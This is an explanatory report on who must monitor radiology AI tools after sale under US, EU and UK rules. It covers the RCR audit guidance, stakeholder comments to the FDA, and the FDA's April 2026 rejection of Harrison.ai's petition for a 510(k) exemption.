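The governor vetoed AB 2575, which would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for relying on AI or declining to. Holland & Knight write that he objected to the bill's standard of proof and doubted that the state's labour commissioner had the medical expertise to judge such cases. Radiologists who fear that a hospital could use a recorded disagreement with the AI against them will therefore not get the bill's specific protection.

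### One prostate tool under two EU laws

Vendors of medical AI in the EU must follow the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, and the AI Act. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical AI that the MDR requires an outside body to assess before sale. In the AI Act, the vendor is called a "provider" and the hospital a "deployer".

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market by then, unless the vendor later changes their design significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an older tool after 2028 without taking on the new duties.

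*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) applies both laws to an AI tool that sorts prostate MRI scans. If the tool rules out significant cancer with sufficient confidence, its result becomes the final diagnosis. Radiologists read the other scans. AI specialists, radiologists and lawyers wrote this legal analysis without collecting data from a working hospital. They placed the tool in the MDR's highest risk class, so some of the duties they list would be lighter for an ordinary tool that assists a radiologist.

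The MDR requires the vendor to gather data on its product actively, not just wait for complaints. The vendor must also report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents, which the AI Act does not require. In the prostate example, the tool might give uncertain results for more and more scans that clearly show advanced cancer. Radiologists would read those scans, so patients might come to no harm, but the vendor could see from the trend that something was going wrong.

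Under the MDR, the vendor must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient dies or unexpectedly becomes much worse, and a serious threat to public health within two. Shojaei and colleagues treat any missed or delayed diagnosis of significant prostate cancer as an incident, and say a hospital should report a suspected serious incident if it finds several among the scans the tool ruled out. The AI Act has similar deadlines, but for medical devices it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. A missed cancer would therefore usually need a report only under the MDR.

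The two laws overlap in other ways that need not double the work. A vendor can keep one set of technical documents for both, and Shojaei and colleagues suggest that hospitals send reports through the channels they already use for other devices. If an investigation finds, for example, that the tool misses more cancers on scans taken with certain settings, the vendor has to warn its users. The hospital might then send all such scans to a radiologist until the vendor corrects the software.

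The vendor needs data from hospitals to notice such a pattern, but the MDR doesn't oblige hospitals to supply them. The AI Act fills part of this gap by giving hospitals duties. A hospital will have to assign oversight to trained people with suitable authority, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions. If it finds a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor and the authorities.

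The hospital's duty to monitor therefore depends on how specific the vendor's instructions are. The hospital has a clear task if the manual sets a monthly sample and an alarm threshold, but little to follow if the manual recommends only "periodic review".

Shojaei and colleagues want hospitals to record more than the legal minimum. Their list includes the AI's confidence scores, the model version, the scanner settings and every time a user overrides the result. Software can record most of this. They also want users to give a brief reason for each override, which takes radiologists' time, though far less than rating every result.

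### Does human oversight mean reading every scan?

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Shojaei and colleagues point out that this could mean verifying each result, for instance by confirming that the tool has marked a real tumour, or checking that the system is working properly by storing and reviewing its logs.

If a radiologist has to confirm every negative result from the prostate tool, the hospital saves no time, because radiologists still read every scan. Shojaei and colleagues argue that routine review of every result may be unnecessary if the tool rules out cancer about as reliably as expert radiologists do and sends uncertain cases to a person. They also doubt that clinicians can stay vigilant for long when they use AI routinely under time pressure.

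Their argument is convincing for a tool with strong evidence behind it, but the hospital still has to know that the tool works on its own patients. Someone also has to be able to override it, which is difficult when no radiologist opens the scan. Shojaei and colleagues therefore divide oversight among several groups. The staff who operate the MRI scanner can flag poor images, urologists and pathologists can report cancers that the AI's result doesn't explain, and radiologists can check a random sample of the scans it ruled out.

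They suggest rereading a fixed proportion of the scans the AI rules out, which may be too few at a single hospital. In a study they cite, this kind of triage cut radiologists' workload by 12.5%. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 prostate MRI scans a year, the AI rules out 125 of them, and a radiologist rereads one in ten. If all 13 reread scans are clear, the hospital can conclude only that the miss rate is probably below 21%. If all 125 were reread and found clear, that limit would fall to about 2.4%, but the rereading would use up the time saved.

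The AI Act requires hospitals to provide effective oversight, but it leaves them to decide how many scans someone must reread and when to stop using the tool. Shojaei and colleagues want regulators and standards bodies to define the minimum checks, the thresholds for action and the division of work between hospitals and vendors before such tools enter routine use.

### The UK's four steps

British law also makes the vendor responsible for post-market surveillance. The regulations for Great Britain, which took effect on 16 June 2025, require vendors to have a surveillance plan and to report serious incidents within the same 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines as the MDR. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

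The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives NHS radiology and cancer departments more practical advice than either US or EU law. The college says departments should name one person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director. It then describes four steps.

1. The department lists its AI tools, with the company, the brand name, the current version, and the years in which it installed the tool and that version. The law has required this since October 2024 for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The college suggests adding other tools, such as those for MRI.
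2. It decides what to monitor under the headings "people", "process" and "product": whether staff use the tool as intended, whether it receives and returns every relevant scan promptly, and whether its findings are accurate.
3. It collects data. This includes auditing the AI's results against pathology or patient outcomes where possible, tracking disagreements with radiologists, and looking for changes in patients or scanners. The vendor should supply figures on processing times and failures.
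4. It acts on problems by contacting the vendor, discussing errors at the department's learning meetings and telling other hospitals that use the same tool.

Of these four steps, the college presents only the list of tools as a specific legal requirement for AI. NHS organisations must also follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0160, when they introduce health IT, and the college thinks this makes them responsible for checking that the vendor has a proper surveillance system. It provides questions for them to ask, such as how the vendor detects drift, whether it collects incidents from all its sites, and whether it retests performance after an update.

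The college tells departments to report incidents through the hospital's own system and the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the vendor is involved. Its definition of an adverse incident includes events that almost caused an injury or affected a patient's diagnosis. A bleed that the AI missed but a radiologist caught in time could therefore be worth reporting in the UK, while a US hospital would probably have no duty to report it.

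An illustrative case in the guidance shows why a department has to monitor people as well as software. A hospital used an AI tool to move urgent head CTs up the queue, but the tool was not approved for children. The radiographer who scanned a child noticed an abnormality but told nobody, assuming the AI would flag it. The report came several hours late. Checking the tool's accuracy on adults would not have uncovered this. The department responded by putting every child's head CT at the top of the list.

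In another case, a routine software update on a mammography machine caused an AI tool to flag nearly half of all studies for recall, three times as many as before. The clinical team noticed, and a new threshold for the updated images brought the rate back to normal. The hospital knew about the update and the vendor knew how the threshold worked, so neither could easily have solved the problem alone. In the US, a vendor would probably want a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that covered this kind of recalibration in advance.

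### What the college's example audit can detect

The Royal College of Radiologists also describes how a department could audit a tool that looks for pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The audit begins in "shadow mode", in which the tool analyses X-rays but clinicians can't see the results, so it can't influence radiologists' reports until it goes live.

Shadow mode also lets the department calculate an "enhanced detection rate", which is the share of confirmed cases that the AI caught and the radiologist missed. If experts confirm 50 cases and the AI found four that were missing from the reports, the rate is 8%. The hospital can use this figure to judge whether the tool is worth buying before spending more on monitoring.

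After the tool goes live, the simplest version of the audit checks only the X-rays that the AI flagged. This takes little work and gives the positive predictive value, but it can't reveal a pneumothorax that the AI missed. The fuller version uses software to search the reports and has an expert review cases where the AI and the report disagree, so it still misses errors that both share.

The college accepts this when a department only wants to detect change, provided it always uses the same method. That is reasonable as long as radiologists don't come to rely more on the AI, which could hide a decline.

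The college gives a rise in the disagreement rate from 3% to 8% between two audits as an example of a result that should prompt a review. If each audit covered 100 cases, that would be a rise from three disagreements to eight, which could easily be chance. By a standard approximation, the department needs about 320 cases in each audit for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The college leaves sample sizes and thresholds to local governance meetings, where people may not have the statistical training to set them.

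The guidance also assumes resources that many departments lack. The college calls for help from medical physicists, engineers, IT staff and data protection teams, and acknowledges that not every NHS trust has software that can search reports automatically. It believes trusts without the software can get equivalent assurance on a smaller scale by reviewing fewer cases by hand. But a smaller audit would be less likely to detect a real decline.

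The college says funding is essential but provides none, and it does not estimate the hours involved. It advises departments to concentrate on the tools that could do the most harm, so that monitoring does not cancel the productivity gained from AI. The person the department names could easily end up with the responsibility but no time to carry it out.

### Voluntary standards in Europe and America

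In 2024, Brady and colleagues published a statement for five radiology societies. It is addressed to developers, regulators and buyers in several countries, so it can't assign legal duties to any of them. It advises comparing AI results with final reports. The British guidance gives the same advice and also calls for a named person and a route for reporting incidents.

The European Society of Radiology has issued recommendations for applying the AI Act in radiology. Shojaei and colleagues say these recommendations revealed gaps in implementation, but they found published work on the two EU laws too general to show how the rules would operate in practice. They tried to provide that detail with a prostate example, and still ended by asking for clearer rules on oversight.

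In the United States, the American College of Radiology's voluntary ARCH-AI programme requires a hospital to take part in the Assess-AI registry and monitor how its AI tools perform. The hospital also needs a group that governs its use of AI, an inventory of its tools, and a process for choosing them and training staff. The commitment to monitor accuracy goes well beyond the FDA's reporting rules, but a hospital can leave the programme without breaking the law.

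A voluntary programme is most likely to attract hospitals that already have the staff to meet its conditions. Small hospitals, which have the fewest cases and perhaps nobody to lead the work, would benefit most from a shared registry but are the least likely to have someone with time to apply.

### Duties by party

The table covers the main duties and advice specific to AI tools and medical devices.

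| Party | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, binding | Run a quality system, investigate complaints, report serious harm and dangerous malfunctions. In California from January 2027, reduce the risk of bias and give users documentation. | Actively collect performance data, report serious incidents and trends in minor ones, warn users. From August 2028, build in logging and human oversight. | In Great Britain, keep a surveillance plan and report serious incidents to the MHRA. In Northern Ireland, follow the MDR. |
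| Vendor, advice or option | Describe performance monitoring in applications (draft FDA guidance). Seek a PCCP for planned updates. | Agree with hospitals who collects which data. | Answer hospitals' questions about drift, updates and incidents. |
| Health system, binding | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. In California from January 2027, monitor tools with a known or foreseeable risk of bias. | From August 2028, monitor according to the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversight, keep logs and report serious incidents. | List software that interprets images made with ionising radiation. Follow NHS clinical safety standards. |
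| Health system, advice | Join ARCH-AI and Assess-AI, and monitor accuracy. | Reread a random sample of scans that no radiologist has read. | Name a responsible person, audit each tool in proportion to its risk, report incidents and share findings. |
| Radiologist, binding | In California from January 2027, exercise independent judgment when using AI. | No separate monitoring duty under the MDR or AI Act. The hospital may assign oversight to radiologists. | No separate monitoring duty under device law. |
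| Radiologist, advice | Help review cases on which the AI and the report disagree. | Check samples and take part in reviews of errors. | Report errors, question doubtful results and discuss them at learning meetings. |

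## How did hospitals, doctors, vendors and patients answer the FDA in 2025?

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices once they are in use. It received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. Hospital and surgeon associations wanted vendors to do the monitoring, while vendor associations wanted no new duties. Radiologists and pathologists were more willing to do part of the work themselves.

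### What the FDA wanted to know

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) contained six groups of questions and was open until 1 December under docket FDA-2025-N-4203. The agency asked what people measure and over what period, which tools they use, where their data come from, what prompts a closer look, how users' habits affect a device, and what obstacles they have met. It was most interested in methods that clinicians or patients already use on a large scale. One question was how respondents balance expert review against automated monitoring, a balance that largely determines how many hours the work takes.

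None of the questions asked who should do the monitoring or pay for it, but many respondents told the FDA anyway.

The request changed no rules. The FDA called it a basis for discussion, not draft or final guidance. Lawyers still took notice because the agency had written that the tests behind many AI devices "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA Law Blog's *Request for Comments* (2025) says this wording should give manufacturers pause. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that most of the agency's earlier guidance on real-world evidence concerned one-time studies, whereas this request concerned continuous monitoring.

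### Hospitals and surgeons assign the work to vendors

The American Hospital Association (AHA), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, wrote in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It asked for standards that specify what vendors should measure, which results should trigger further evaluation, and what vendors must tell users. A vendor might retest a device periodically or monitor it continuously, depending on the device's risk.

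The AHA's first reason is that many AI systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard for hospitals to identify. This is a better argument for making vendors explain and repair errors than for excusing hospitals from looking for them. Medica's auditors found missed bleeds without seeing the tool's probability scores, but only the vendor could retrain the model.

The AHA's second reason is that rural hospitals and others with few resources may not have the staff. Many of them have not adopted AI tools. The AHA wants federal agencies to develop training, technical help and possibly grants for them. This objection is harder to answer because, under the assumptions used earlier, even an automated check takes 11 to 12 hours per tool, and a small hospital would still have too few patients for a precise result.

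Hospitals might still pay for monitoring if vendors had to do it. The AHA itself complained that vendors often pass on FDA application fees through higher prices, and vendors could do the same with monitoring costs.

The AHA also wants better reports of harm. The FDA's reporting system has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but no fields for risks specific to AI. The AHA suggested recording whether the algorithm is stable and whether the patients it is now used on differ from those in its training data. The second field would be useful, but hard for a vendor or hospital to fill in alone, because the vendor has the training data and the hospital has the patients' records.

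To save resources, the AHA asked the FDA to leave clinical decision support software out of any monitoring standards if the law already excludes it from device regulation. Radiology tools would not benefit, because the exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, as the AHA explained in *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026). The AHA also suggested that vendors with detailed monitoring plans could obtain 510(k) clearance for more uses with fewer applications.

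The American College of Surgeons also supported monitoring but wanted vendors to do it instead of surgeons or other clinicians, MedTech Dive reports. Surgeons may still have to supply some of the evidence, because an operation can reveal that a scan result was wrong, and the vendor won't know unless someone tells them.

### Vendors point to the rules they already follow

AdvaMed, a trade association for device companies, told the FDA to rely on existing quality rules. It argued that no single approach to monitoring suits every AI device, and that duplicative or prescriptive requirements could undermine patient safety and innovation. It is right that no single approach suits every device, since a check that works for a triage tool may be useless for one that measures kidneys. But regulators can require monitoring without prescribing one method. The EU already requires vendors of all kinds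 of medical devices to actively collect performance data.

RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the rules another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), had in mind were the parts of the ISO 13485 standard on monitoring feedback, handling complaints, dealing with faulty products, and making improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already review device logs and complaints.

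A careful vendor could build a good monitoring system on these rules. However, radiologists cannot complain about a missed bleed they have not noticed, and a logged negative result does not show whether the patient was bleeding.

MDMA also argued that locked models may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after sale, whereas models that keep learning from new data could need special checks. Continual learning does add a risk, because the model can change for the worse without anyone approving the change. But a locked model's performance can still drift when patients or scanners change, as in the Royal College of Radiologists' mammography example. The FDA had mentioned changes in patients and data inputs in its request, and ACR told the agency that usage affects a device's performance "even when the underlying model remains the same".

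In a related mistake, the AHA's letter describes AI tools in general as "continually updating", which is untrue of locked tools. A hospital that believed this might watch for new versions of the model and overlook a change to its own scanners.

The AHA and MDMA both called for a "risk-based" approach but meant different things by it. The AHA wanted the FDA to concentrate on tools that diagnose or treat disease, so a locked tool for detecting bleeding in the brain would probably get close attention. On MDMA's argument, the same tool might need no monitoring at all. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers, also wanted oversight to match risk, from compulsory studies of high-risk devices to lighter rules for administrative software.

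### What patients wanted the FDA to count

Andrea Downing, president of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that patients experience an AI error as extra visits and tests, confusion about why their care has changed, or distress. She said traditional measures rarely capture these burdens and asked the FDA to include them when it evaluates devices. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who has a chronic illness, wanted patients to know when AI is used in their care and when a vendor updates the model (MedTech Dive quotes both).

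Measuring extra appointments and patient distress would add to the usual comparison of the AI result with the radiologist's report, because neither shows what happened to the patient afterwards. Hospitals could count extra appointments from their own records. To measure distress, they would have to ask patients, who can hardly report a problem with an AI tool if nobody has told them the hospital used one.

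A count of extra visits alone would make the extra recalls in the MASAI trial look bad, even though very few of them were false alarms. A hospital would therefore have to record what each extra visit led to, and compare the total with the total from before it used the tool.

### Radiologists accept local testing, with conditions

The American College of Radiology (ACR) told the FDA that hospitals should test a tool locally before they rely on it. Some hospitals spend three to six months on this. They first run the tool on cases with known answers, away from patient care, and then try it on a limited number of current patients. If both stages go well, they release it to all users and begin continuous monitoring.

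ACR also wants hospitals to reassess a tool after each model update, after a change of scanner or imaging protocol, and when they begin to serve different patients, for instance after buying another hospital. If performance falls, the hospital should notify the vendor and audit the tool to find the cause. If patients are at risk, it can suspend the tool or undo the latest change. The hospital can do most of this without understanding the model, but it depends on the vendor to fix a faulty one.

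The ACR's main condition was that monitoring be automated. It said that staff in a busy practice have too little time and too many scans to monitor AI manually, which fits the earlier estimates of the hours involved. It also acknowledged that current methods do not work well for tools that produce measurements, or for risk scores, which only a later diagnosis can confirm.

ACR also asked the FDA to count participation in a registry such as Assess-AI towards vendors' post-market surveillance commitments. Vendors could use a registry to see how their tools perform at many hospitals, which they can rarely see for themselves. But ACR would benefit from the change, because it runs Assess-AI and charges participating sites. ACR did not specify what a vendor would have to contribute, so a vendor could get credit for data that hospitals had collected, checked and paid to submit.

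The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) described a more regular schedule, telling the FDA that radiology departments compare a model's local performance each month with its performance at similar institutions, and that people review it once a year. The society did not name the departments or give any results, so its letter may describe good practice more than common practice. Most of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed were not monitoring any AI.

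RSNA wants hospitals to investigate when a result is several standard deviations from its historical average, or when several consecutive results fall on the same side of that average. It did not set the number of deviations or results. With a limit of three deviations, which is common, the first rule can miss a lot.

Suppose a hospital does 500 head scans a month and its AI tool for detecting bleeds agrees with correct radiology reports 93.5% of the time, the agreement rate in the Medica audit. The monthly rate has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, so an alarm set three standard deviations below the average would sound below roughly 90.2%. If the tool's sensitivity dropped from 86% to 50%, so that it missed half of all bleeds, agreement would fall only to about 90.5%, because most patients have no bleed. The alarm would then sound in fewer than half of all months. An alarm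 triggered by eight consecutive monthly results below the average would very probably catch the decline, but it would take eight months.

The society also recommends recalculating the average after a scanner upgrade or similar change. Staff should check the tool's accuracy first. Otherwise, if the upgrade has made the tool worse, its new error rate becomes the standard for judging later results.

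When performance falls, RSNA advises looking first for causes outside the model. It says new scanners with unfamiliar labels, or temporary staff who use the tool incorrectly, cause trouble far more often than drift does. RSNA gave no figures for this, but the routing failures at the Mayo Clinic are consistent with it. If RSNA is right, hospitals would have to do much of the monitoring themselves, whatever the law requires of vendors, because a vendor can't correct a hospital's scanner labels or train its temporary staff.

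The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents specialists in health data, wanted continuous monitoring to be standard practice. AMIA (2025) suggested that AI models that change after release may need something like drug safety surveillance, with set triggers for retesting or correction. It also wanted separate results for different groups of patients, and it wanted hospitals to share their combined findings. It recommended that committees of clinicians, data specialists and technical experts at each institution play a central role in oversight, but did not estimate how much time this would take.

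### Pathologists already do this for laboratory tests

The College of American Pathologists' *CAP Response to FDA Measuring and Evaluating AI Performance* (2025) shows that some doctors don't regard monitoring as the vendor's job. US law requires laboratories to run quality control on a test at least once each day they use it and to verify its calibration every six months. Laboratories that the college accredits must also take part in external proficiency testing, or an alternative assessment, at least twice a year. The college considers this timetable appropriate for AI devices too.

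A pathologist who directs a laboratory is therefore used to checking products that the FDA has already cleared. Radiology departments have no equivalent federal duty to check their AI tools. The college says that only a limited number of laboratories use AI, and that those laboratories use relatively few models, so pathologists' willingness to check AI has been little tested.

The college also said that proficiency testing, one of its own methods, may not work for AI. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends identical specimens to many laboratories and compares the results. An AI tool depends more heavily on local data, so it could do well on the shared specimens and badly on the laboratory's own. In radiology, a locked tool would return the same answers every time a vendor reran a fixed set of test scans, even if a new scanner had made it miss half the bleeds at one hospital. The college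 therefore wants laboratories to check the tool's local performance and the stability of its input data.

In return, it asked vendors for much more information, including case-by-case results from their validation studies for both the AI and the human experts. A laboratory could then compare those results with its own.

### One failing tool under two proposals

If a scanner update lowered a haemorrhage tool's sensitivity from 86% to 70% and the other figures from the Medica audit stayed the same, the share of scans the tool flags would fall from 12.5% to 11.2%.

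Under AdvaMed's proposal, the vendor continues to follow the existing quality rules. If the hospital sends it logs, it may notice that the share of scans flagged has fallen to 11.2%. But the same fall would occur if the tool's sensitivity had stayed the same and the share of patients with a bleed had dropped from 8.5% to 6.8%. The vendor can't tell these two causes apart without the radiology reports, and it may not know about the scanner update.

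The AHA's proposal would give the vendor a duty to monitor its model but would not by itself give it the radiology reports, and the AHA's letter did not offer to supply them. ACR mentioned that some hospitals have agreements to share images and final reports with vendors, but it said these were for training and improving later versions of a model. A vendor could use similar agreements for monitoring if hospitals were willing to sign them and someone had time to prepare the data.

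The hospital could link the decline to the update and stop using the tool. It would be up to the vendor to change the threshold or retrain the model, and the vendor would need examples of the missed bleeds to do so. Neither trade groups nor hospitals said who would collect those examples.

### What the FDA has done since

The FDA does not appear to have published a reply to the 2025 comments or set monitoring requirements based on them. According to the FDA's summary of a meeting on mental health devices, agency staff presented the request for comments to advisers while it was still open, along with the agency's draft guidance on AI devices. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that AdvaMed and MDMA had also asked for changes to that draft guidance.

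The FDA's next consultation was its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which again set no requirements. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counted 26 questions in it, some about monitoring after sale. The discussion paper covers devices that depend on generative AI, and Mesko found no such devices on the FDA's authorised list, so it does not settle who should monitor the radiology tools hospitals already use.

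According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a framework that takes account of a device's autonomy and the harm a wrong output could cause, which gives some idea of what the agency might mean by "risk-based". A locked model that acts without a doctor could rank high on both and so need monitoring, contrary to MDMA's view that locked models may need none.

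The paper also raises a problem that hospitals and vendors largely passed over in their 2025 arguments. A generative device may be built on a general-purpose "foundation model", and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that vendors may need to monitor that model as well as their own. If another company supplies the foundation model, the vendor could be responsible for a product whose inner workings it can't inspect, much as hospitals are today.

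Five days before the paper came out, the American Hospital Association again asked for monitoring standards for vendors. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, about five times as many as the 2025 request. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the FDA still planned to develop a policy.

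## Why did the FDA refuse to trade review before sale for monitoring after it?

In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let established vendors launch certain new AI tools without 510(k) clearance, offering more monitoring in exchange for less review. The Australian company's software helps radiologists interpret chest X-rays and head CTs. At the time, the FDA was still collecting comments on how to monitor AI devices. It refused the request on 1 April 2026, partly because radiologists reading a scan often can't tell whether the AI is right.

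### What Harrison.ai offered

The petition covered software that marks possible abnormalities, software that estimates whether a lesion is cancer, products that do both, and triage tools. According to the notice the FDA (2025) published in December, a vendor needed only one earlier clearance to qualify. For a new triage tool, that clearance had to be for triage, and for the other three types, it could be for any of those three. A vendor whose only cleared product marked spots on chest X-rays could therefore have launched one that estimates whether a breast lesion is cancer.

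In return, the vendor would have had to write and carry out a plan for monitoring the product's performance after sale, let users export the AI's results, put the instructions for use inside the software, and sell only to sites that trained their users. The main users would have had to be people who could interpret the images without the AI. Existing rules on quality systems, complaints and recalls would have stayed in force. The company estimated in its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, that the affected product types made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list.

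These terms would have helped hospitals somewhat. Software needs access to AI results to compare them with radiology reports, and exportable results would have made that access easier.

Harrison.ai argued that FDA review before sale delayed AI software and limited access to it. The company called the American process "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", in passages quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. At the time, it had eight FDA clearances covering 12 findings. Its later blog post, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, argued that radiologists in Sydney or London can use software that detects hundreds of findings, while those in Chicago or Houston cannot. The post's example was a chest X-ray taken at night in a rural American hospital, which may wait a long time for a radiologist. Software that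 checked it for many diseases at once might catch a lung cancer earlier.

The company also says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. That figure shows limited use, but it doesn't show that FDA review is the cause. In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that the agency cleared through the 510(k) route in 2025. American hospitals therefore have many products to choose from, though they may lack products that each cover many findings. Quibim, another vendor, told the FDA that companies have to seek narrow clearances for single findings, although radiologists look for many things on each scan.

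Harrison.ai wrote that the exemption, "by moving some evaluation to post-market", would give vendors more freedom to choose how they tested their products. Some of what vendors must now show the FDA before sale would then have emerged only once hospitals were using the products.

### Why the petition had to rely on radiologists

The law lets the FDA exempt a moderate-risk device from 510(k) review if review is not necessary to assure its safety and effectiveness. If the agency had not answered the petition within 180 days of receiving it, the law would have treated the petition as granted in the second half of April 2026.

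The FDA generally considers four factors. The first three are whether the device has a significant history of false claims or inherent risks, whether the features that make it safe and effective are well established, and whether changes to it would be likely to put it in a different risk class. The fourth is whether users could readily detect changes that could affect safety, by looking or by routine testing, before they cause harm. If users could not, the changes must not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.

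A device with visible faults, such as a lamp that grows dim, passes this test easily. It is hard to argue that diagnostic software could get worse without increasing the risk of a wrong diagnosis, so Harrison.ai argued instead that changes "are readily detected by users, licensed radiologists, through visual examination" of the images, or through routine testing.

Alex Azar, the US health secretary in the first Trump administration, had earlier tried to exempt such devices. Just before leaving office, he proposed ending 510(k) review for as many as 83 types of moderate-risk device. The Biden administration rejected the plan, which radiology advocates had called "extraordinarily concerning", according to Health Imaging's *HHS rejects proposal weakening AI oversight that radvocates labeled ‘extraordinarily concerning’*.

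### What the radiologists' college feared

ACR asked its members about the petition in January 2026 and wrote to the FDA on 24 February. According to ACR, members feared that the exemption would shift responsibility for a tool's safety from the FDA and the vendor to hospitals and radiologists, "without any corresponding change in payment policy or reimbursement". American radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large institutions might take on the work without extra payment, but most practices, especially small ones, may lack the resources to check a tool themselves and would have to rely on the vendor's assurances.

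The earlier labour estimates support this concern, because checking a tool takes about as long at a small hospital as at a large one. But small practices already rely on vendors' assurances for tools the FDA has cleared. The exemption would have made this worse by removing the only outside review those tools get before they reach a practice.

The FDA publishes a summary of each 510(k) clearance, and ACR called these summaries the public's main source on how a device works and where it falls short. Exempt products would also have had no summaries, so hospitals would have had to do more checking with less information. ACR members were also unsure how courts might view a radiologist's liability for using an exempt tool, and they doubted that the FDA could deal with problems promptly if many such tools reached the market at once.

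ACR made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted a modified version of the petition, and did not ask the agency to reject it. The most demanding recommendation was compulsory participation in an independent national registry. A vendor would have had to show that its product could send data to the registry, and could have sold it only to sites that had signed a contract to take part for as long as they used the product. ACR argued that a registry would detect drift early and let people outside the company judge whether the exemption was working.

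ACR named its own registry, Assess-AI, as an example, so it stood to gain members and fees if the FDA agreed. The argument for an outside registry is still sound, because a vendor that designs its own monitoring can choose measures that make its product look good. But the condition would have added to the unpaid work that worried ACR's members. A small practice that wanted an exempt tool would have had to join a registry, supply data and, if the registry worked like Assess-AI, find someone to review discordant cases. ACR did not say who would pay for this.

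ACR also wanted the earlier clearance to be relevant to the new product. Experience with a chest CT tool could count towards an abdominal CT tool, but clearance of a tool for flat chest X-rays should not count towards one for three-dimensional CT. Otherwise, a company might seek an easy clearance to avoid review of a harder product. ACR recommended that vendors publish summaries of their monitoring plans and results, and that the FDA audit the monitoring, partly at random.

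Finally, ACR asked for a new way to report performance problems, because the FDA's existing database of device reports, called MAUDE, depends on complaints. ACR explained that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a finding rarely considers the disagreement serious enough to interrupt work and file a report. The radiologist just puts the correct conclusion in the patient's report, so the FDA never learns that the tool was wrong.

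### Who else wrote to the FDA

According to Carey, the petition drew more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. Innolitics (2026), a consultancy, analysed only 20 of them and found six in favour, six against and eight in favour under certain conditions. It counted ACR among the opponents, which simplifies ACR's position.

Lunit, a vendor that supported the petition, argued that repeating the 510(k) process "for every minor software update or new lesion type" adds less and less safety while raising costs. Quibim also supported the petition, provided that vendors were required to disclose more about their products and train users.

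Lunit's argument is reasonable for minor updates, but RSNA pointed out that the exemption would also have let entirely new products into clinical use without FDA review, including products based on novel designs or data. Detecting a new type of lesion is not always a minor change either, since a tool that reliably finds large lung nodules may be poor at finding faint ones.

At least one vendor, RevealDx, opposed the exemption. It had obtained an FDA clearance that same month, and it asked the agency to reject the petition "in its entirety" because nobody had established how well monitoring after sale works for these products. The new clearance might have qualified RevealDx for the exemption, so it may have been opposing a change that would have benefited it, but keeping the review would also have protected it from competitors that would otherwise have skipped it.

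The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, wrote that the current system "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms". The Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging called the proposal "a dangerous gamble with patient lives" (Radiology Business quotes both).

Others doubted that anyone was ready to do the monitoring. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the FDA itself had recognised that its market surveillance was "inadequate", according to STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026). Gary Weissman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told STAT that the FDA and health systems had "woefully insufficient" infrastructure for monitoring AI.

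### The FDA's answer

The FDA rejected the petition point by point in a 16-page letter. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency argued the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the law did not allow it. Some observers had thought the FDA might agree to at least part of the petition. The Trump administration had told it to remove barriers for health AI companies, and the new head of its digital health centre had once worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary, as *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026) noted.

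The FDA first disputed that one clearance shows a vendor can be trusted with the next product. It wrote that a company with a clearance may not be proficient in the processes used to develop even the cleared device. This could happen if the company bought the product from someone else. Skill at one task also does not automatically carry over to another. A detection tool has to find lesions, while a diagnostic tool scores a lesion the user has already picked out, so the two need different test cases and reference standards.

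The agency supported this with its own records. Carey reports that the FDA looked at all the 510(k) applications it had cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software. It had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of the applications came from vendors that already had authorisation for a similar device.

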